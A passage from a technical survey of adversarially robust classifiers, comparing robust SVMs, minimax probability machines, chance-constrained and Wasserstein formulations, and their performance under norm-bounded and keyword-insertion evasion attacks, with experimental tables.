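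Goodfellow and colleagues contrast adversarial training with an ordinary penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The adversarial term is inside the loss, so its effect disappears once a point is classified confidently enough, while the weight penalty continues to apply. On a neural network for handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with r = 0.25, but a weight penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the training error above 5%.

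They also tested the worst corner of the cube on a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, but 99% when they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 784 pixels, such a change has a Euclidean length of 7. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) points out that much of this length has little effect, because the attack changes pixels with tiny weights as much as important ones. A change proportional to the weights produced nearly the same error rate with less distortion.

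Papers on adversarial perturbations still use the robust SVM. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) states the maximum-norm version, without an offset, and defines "adversarial support vectors" as the training points that lie exactly on the margin after the worst perturbation.

Giving every training point a Euclidean uncertainty ball of the same radius changes only the ordinary SVM's penalty. A well-tuned SVM could therefore find any linear classifier that adversarial training with a Euclidean limit produces, though training with a maximum-norm limit can produce others.

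The smallest perturbation that moves a new input x to the boundary of a linear classifier can be computed whether or not the classifier was trained robustly. Its length is |w·x + b|/‖w‖ in the Euclidean norm and |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁ in the maximum norm. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and a score w·x + b of 1.4, these are 1.4 and 1.0. Robust training is meant to make such distances large, but an unseen input may still lie right next to the boundary.

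### What each method assumed

In most of the papers, the perturbations do not come from an adversary. Couellan and Jan, for example, mention living cells that move under the microscope and details too small for it to resolve. The tests in these papers used added noise or deleted measurements. However, the worst-case error that Shivaswamy and colleagues measured is the error under an attack that can move each test point only within its ellipsoid. Xu and colleagues did mention an adversary, the spam sender who alters messages to get past a filter, and cited a 2006 method by Globerson and Roweis that guards against deleted features.

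The table lists the main methods. Its last column gives the largest attack that the constraint is guaranteed to cover for any weights. For methods that work point by point, this value applies to training points with slack below 1.

| Method | Set assumed | Source of its size | Surrounds | Covers | Attack withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM, separable data | Equal balls | Training makes it as large as possible | Point | Every position | Euclidean, below 1/‖w‖ |
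| El Ghaoui's cubes, 2002 | Equal cubes | Training makes it as large as possible | Point | Every position | Maximum norm, below 1/‖w‖₁ |
| Trafalis and Alwazzi, 2003 | Equal balls | The user | Point | Every position | Euclidean, r |
| Interval data, 2003 | Boxes | Standard errors times one scale | Point | Every position | Maximum norm, smallest half-width |
| Robust Liknon, 2004 | Ellipsoids | Range of each gene's values | Point | Every position | Euclidean, shortest half-axis |
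| Bi and Zhang, 2004 | Balls | Noise estimates or tuning | Point | At least one position | None |
| Gaussian chance constraint, 2004 | Normal errors | Covariance of filled-in values | Point | Probability 1 − η | Euclidean, Φ⁻¹(1 − η) × smallest standard deviation |
| Distribution-free chance constraint, 2006 | Any errors with given moments | Covariance of filled-in values | Point | Probability 1 − η | Euclidean, √((1 − η)/η) × smallest standard deviation |
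| Bernstein constraint, 2009–2010 | Independent errors with known ranges and means | Known ranges | Point | Probability 1 − η | Euclidean, √(2 ln(1/η)) × smallest νⱼhⱼ |
| Wasserstein chance constraint, one per point | Distributions within average distance ε | The user | Point | Probability 1 − η | Euclidean, ε/η |
| Maggioni and Spinelli, 2023 | Feature-space ball containing an input ball | The user | Point | Every position | r, in the chosen norm |
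| MPM, 2001 | Any distribution with given moments | Training sample | Class | Share α | None at the stated α |
| Robust MPM, 2002 | The same, with errors in the moments | The user | Class | Share 1 − 1/(1 + (κ − ν)²) | Euclidean, ν × smallest standard deviation |
| Core sets, 2025 | Distributions close to an ellipsoid | Tuning | Class | Probability 1 − η | None at the stated η |

The smallest standard deviation is taken over all directions, so it is zero when only some pixels of an image are missing. The ellipsoid then has no width in the directions of the observed pixels, and an attacker who changes one of them moves the image outside it. The chance constraint therefore guarantees robustness only to attacks of radius zero, even when η is very small.

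The robust MPM's entry assumes the estimated moments are correct. If the user chose ν to cover estimation error, the same ν cannot also cover an attack.

### Noise and attack in 784 dimensions

Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each pixel of a 784-pixel image gives a noise vector δ with a typical length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. But only the component of δ along w affects the score, and w·δ has a standard deviation of only 0.1‖w‖ because the pixels' contributions mostly cancel.

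A Gaussian chance constraint with η = 0.05 requires a margin of 1.64 × 0.1‖w‖, or about 0.16‖w‖. An attacker can direct the entire perturbation along w, so this margin covers attacks only up to a Euclidean radius of 0.16. The distribution-free constraint covers attacks up to a radius of 0.44. The classifier tolerates random noise 17 times as long as the shortest attack that could exceed the Gaussian margin.

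If the weights have equal size and the perturbation is measured in the maximum norm, an attacker uses up the Gaussian margin by changing each pixel by 0.006, which is one and a half of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image. Using up the distribution-free margin takes a change of four grey levels per pixel. The noise changes a typical pixel by about 25 grey levels.

Covering every attack of the same length as typical noise would require γ = 28. This corresponds to η = 1/785, or about 0.13%, under the distribution-free formula, and to about 10⁻¹⁷² under the Gaussian formula. A cautious user could conceivably choose the first value. Because the distribution-free constraint allows for the worst-case noise distribution, it also gives some protection against attacks, though it was not designed for that.

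The factor of √784 generalizes to other dimensions. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier in d dimensions tolerates random noise with a norm about √d times that of the smallest adversarial perturbation. For d = 784 and a 5% chance of error, the theorem guarantees a factor of at least 10, and the Gaussian calculation above gives 17. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) finds the same scaling for Gaussian noise when the classifier's weights are random.

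*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) also covers attackers with partial control. An attacker who can choose the worst change only within a random m-dimensional subspace needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the distance to the boundary. If m is 1% of d, this factor is about 10 however large d is, compared with about √d for a change in a random direction. In the image example, a change of length about 1.6 would then be enough to cross the Gaussian margin, and that is still shorter than the typical noise. The paper extends the result to boundaries with small enough curvature, and its estimates were accurate for the deep networks tested.

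Training on noisy copies of the data fails for the same reason. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to any given attack direction, so the training data rarely includes a harmful example. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network trained without any protection misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits at r = 0.25. The error was 86.2% when training randomly added or subtracted 0.25 from each pixel, and 90.4% when it used uniform noise of up to 0.25. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%.

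### An opponent who moves a whole class

The MPM's bound covers every distribution with the given mean and covariance. It no longer applies when an adversary moves a class, because that also moves the class's mean.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the class means are 4 and 0, both standard deviations are 1, and the threshold is 2, so κ = 2 and the worst-case error is 20%. If the opponent shifts every positive input down by 1, the positive mean falls to 3, one standard deviation from the threshold, and the worst-case error rises to 1/(1 + 1²) = 50%. The robust MPM with ν = 1 gives the same worst-case error.

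An opponent who picks a separate change of up to 1 for each input cannot do worse than that. Such a change causes an error only if the input started at 3 or below, and the one-sided Chebyshev bound limits the probability of this to 50%. In general, an attack of norm r raises the worst-case error on a class with standard deviation s along w to

1 / (1 + (κ − r‖w‖*/s)²),

as long as r‖w‖*/s is below κ. For Gaussian classes the damage is smaller but still serious: in the example, the error rises from 2.3% to 16%.

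The MPM can even make such attacks easier, because it gives more weight to directions in which the classes vary little. If we add a second, uncorrelated measurement to the example, with class means that differ by 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in both classes, the MPM puts 40 times as much weight on it as on the first. κ rises from 2 to 4.47, and the worst-case error falls from 20% to 4.8%. But the Euclidean distance from each class mean to the boundary falls from 2 to 0.25, so an opponent can shift a whole class until its mean reaches the boundary with a perturbation one eighth as large.

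The covariance term of the robust MPM helps here. With ρ = 0.1, it gives the two measurements similar weights, and the means are 1.5 from the boundary. The guaranteed error goes back up to 20%.

### Average budgets and budgets per input

A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability mass moves on average, whereas a norm-bounded attack limits how far each input moves. Suppose four inputs lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2 from the boundary. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.2 can bring two of them to the boundary. If the limit of 0.2 applies only to the average, the attacker can move the inputs by 0.8 in total, which is enough to bring three of them to the boundary. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) describes this flexibility, in which the attacker moves inputs near the boundary only slightly and so can move others farther. *Adversarial Risk via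 Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves that an attacker limited only on average is in general at least as powerful as one limited on each input.

The Wasserstein ball model agrees with norm-bounded adversarial perturbations if the distance between distributions is the largest displacement instead of the average. This distance is called the ∞-Wasserstein distance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that the worst expected loss over a ball of radius r in this distance is the average adversarial loss, with each data point moved to its worst position within r. Adversarial training minimizes this same loss.

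For the hinge loss, the difference can be large. Suppose there are 100 training points and ‖w‖ = 1, with ten points inside the margin and the others all scoring above 1.2. A budget of 0.2 for each point raises the average loss by 0.02, because only the loss on the ten points inside the margin can increase. An average budget of 0.2 raises it by 0.2, because the attacker can move a single point by 20. A classifier that performs well against the average budget therefore also performs well against the same budget per input, but its training must account for changes that no norm-bounded attacker could make.

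*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) covers the cases in between for least-squares regression. It proves that a Wasserstein ball of any order p ≥ 2 is equivalent to adversarial training in which each sample has its own budget and the p-norm of the budgets is bounded. At p = ∞, every sample has the full budget. At p = 2, the budgets are proportional to the prediction errors. For example, two samples with errors of 1 and 3 and a radius of 0.5 have budgets of 0.22 and 0.67 at p = 2, compared with 0.5 each at p = ∞.

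Xu and colleagues considered the same choice with noise in mind. They objected that earlier robust SVMs let every training point suffer its worst error at once, which non-adversarial noise would rarely cause. They limited the total error instead, which gives the ordinary penalty on the weights when the classes overlap. Their objection doesn't hold under attack, because a spammer can alter every message. Limiting the total also guarantees little for any single input. With 1,000 training points, a total of 1 allows one point to move by 1 or all of them by 0.001.

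### When the score is not linear

The closed form r‖w‖* exists because the gradient of a linear score is w everywhere. In a deep network, as in a kernel SVM, the gradient varies with the input, and the most harmful perturbation at one point may be harmless at a nearby one. One must therefore either search for the worst case or bound it.

Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and moved every pixel by r in the direction of the gradient's sign. This single step finds the exact worst case for logistic regression. For a neural network, it is a first-order approximation, like the one Bi and Zhang used for kernels. Later attacks take many small steps and project the input back onto the norm ball after each one.

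Every attack a search finds is real, but the search can miss others, so the accuracy that remains can only overstate the classifier's robustness. Bounds, such as those from interval calculations for kernel SVMs, can understate it instead. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues' neural networks seemed much harder to evade than their SVMs, but the networks' scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term to the search that drew each file towards known legitimate ones, the networks became much easier to evade.

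*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) measures how much the method of searching for a perturbation matters for SVMs with a Gaussian kernel by comparing two maximum-norm attacks. PGD takes repeated steps along the true gradient, while SPSA estimates the gradient from scores at random nearby points. The table gives the accuracy under each attack, in per cent, on images of clothing and of handwritten Japanese characters.

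| r | Clothing, SPSA | Clothing, PGD | Characters, SPSA | Characters, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| 2/255 | 88.4 | 86.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| 8/255 | 82.9 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 82.9 |
| 20/255 | 66.6 | 34.8 | 83.7 | 60.4 |
| 40/255 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 69.2 | 11.4 |

At r = 40/255, the classifier of Japanese characters has 69% accuracy under SPSA but only 11% under PGD, so testing with SPSA alone would overstate its robustness. A stronger attack than PGD might reduce accuracy further. The clothing result also limits what one can conclude from Ranzato and Zanella's certificates. Their Gaussian SVM was provably stable on all 100 digits they tested at r = 0.03, which is about 8/255, but at that radius PGD lowers accuracy on clothing images by 21 percentage points.

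### Attacks that a norm ball misdescribes

A norm ball lets every measurement rise or fall, and treats increases and decreases of the same size equally. Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on a malicious PDF detector that measures how often each of about 100 keywords appears in a file. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF, but removing them tends to corrupt the file. A realistic set of perturbations therefore contains only increases, with a limit on their total. Adding one object to the file may also raise several counts together.

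The classifiers were trained on 500 files at a time, with the threshold set so that 0.5% of legitimate files raised a false alarm. With 5 to 10 added keywords, almost every malicious file got past the linear SVM, whatever the penalty C. The best attack on a linear classifier adds the keyword with the most favourable weight until its count reaches the allowed maximum, then goes on to the next. An attacker who did not know the classifier and trained a substitute on 100 files succeeded nearly as often. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) also reports reliable evasion using a substitute.

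Robust optimization can handle this set as easily as a norm ball. Let malicious files have label +1, and let the attacker add at most d keywords in total. If we ignore the cap on each count, the largest possible drop in the score is d times the size of the most negative weight, so the constraint for a malicious training file is

w·x + b ≥ 1 − ξ + d·t, with t ≥ 0 and t ≥ −wⱼ for every keyword j.

This constraint is linear. Legitimate files keep the ordinary constraint, since nobody disguises them as malware. With weights of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5 and d = 5, the attacker can lower the score by up to 2.5. The norm ball with the same budget would require a margin of 4, because it also lets the attacker remove five copies of the most suspicious keyword.

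For spam, Biggio and colleagues suggest a limit on the number of words the sender can change without losing the message. That limit depends on meaning, which a distance between word counts captures poorly, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewording the whole text may preserve it. Even for images, the acceptable radius depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues justify r = 0.25 for handwritten digits by noting that the pixels are almost all black or white, so people can still read the altered images.

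### Robust SVMs under attack

In *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming*, Kurtz (2022) tested the robust SVM against deliberate perturbation. He scaled every measurement to a standard deviation of 1 and trained linear classifiers with an uncertainty ball of the same radius around each training point, using radii from 0.001 to 0.5. He then attacked each test point with the worst change of a given length. The baseline was a vote among 15 ordinary SVMs trained on resampled data. Kurtz also proposed a robust ensemble of 15 SVMs, trained in turn on data altered to fool the earlier ones. The table gives percentage accuracies under Euclidean attacks, and its last column is for a faster heuristic version of the robust ensemble.

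| Data | Attack radius | Ordinary ensemble | Robust SVM, r = 0.001 | Robust SVM, r = 0.5 | Robust ensemble, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 89.3 |
| Breast cancer | 1 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 92.1 | 77.9 |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 21.4 | 31.4 | 58.6 | 68.6 |
| Digit 3 or other | 0 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| Digit 3 or other | 1 | 70.0 | 41.7 | 87.2 | 88.1 |
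| Digit 3 or other | 2 | 28.6 | 9.4 | 51.7 | 59.4 |
| Digit 7 or other | 0 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Digit 7 or other | 1 | 86.4 | 38.9 | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| Digit 7 or other | 2 | 41.9 | 7.5 | 70.8 | 75.6 |

With r = 0.5, the robust SVM was much more accurate than the ordinary ensemble under strong attacks and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean data. The robust ensemble was even more accurate at the largest radius, but it lost almost six percentage points of clean accuracy on the breast cancer data.

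On the digits, setting r = 0.001 gave far worse results than no protection, probably because the model has no separate penalty on the weights. Kurtz left it out because the term r‖w‖ already regularizes the classifier. But when r is tiny, this term has almost no effect, and on separable data any hyperplane that clears the training points by slightly more than 0.001 can reach zero slack. The solver may therefore return one that passes very close to many of them.

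The same reasoning explains much of the success at r = 0.5. By the rescaling argument for equal balls, this kind of robust SVM is an ordinary SVM whose weight vector has length below 1/r, which is 2 here. A single ordinary SVM with a suitable penalty could probably have matched the robust column, but Kurtz did not include one tuned for accuracy under attack.

He also concludes that Euclidean protection works much better than maximum-norm protection, but in his experiments the attack always used the same norm as the defence. On simulated data with five measurements, the Euclidean defence with r = 0.5 kept 77.5% accuracy against a Euclidean attack of radius 1, while the maximum-norm defence with the same r kept 27.5% against a maximum-norm attack of radius 1. The second attack was much stronger, because with five measurements it can have a Euclidean length of 2.2. A fair comparison would test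 both defences against the same attack.

Small differences in these results mean little. Kurtz describes five random splits for each setting, but every accuracy on the simulated data is a multiple of 2.5%, the change that one point makes in a single test set of 40. The large differences on the digits, where a test set has 360 images, are much too big to be due to chance.
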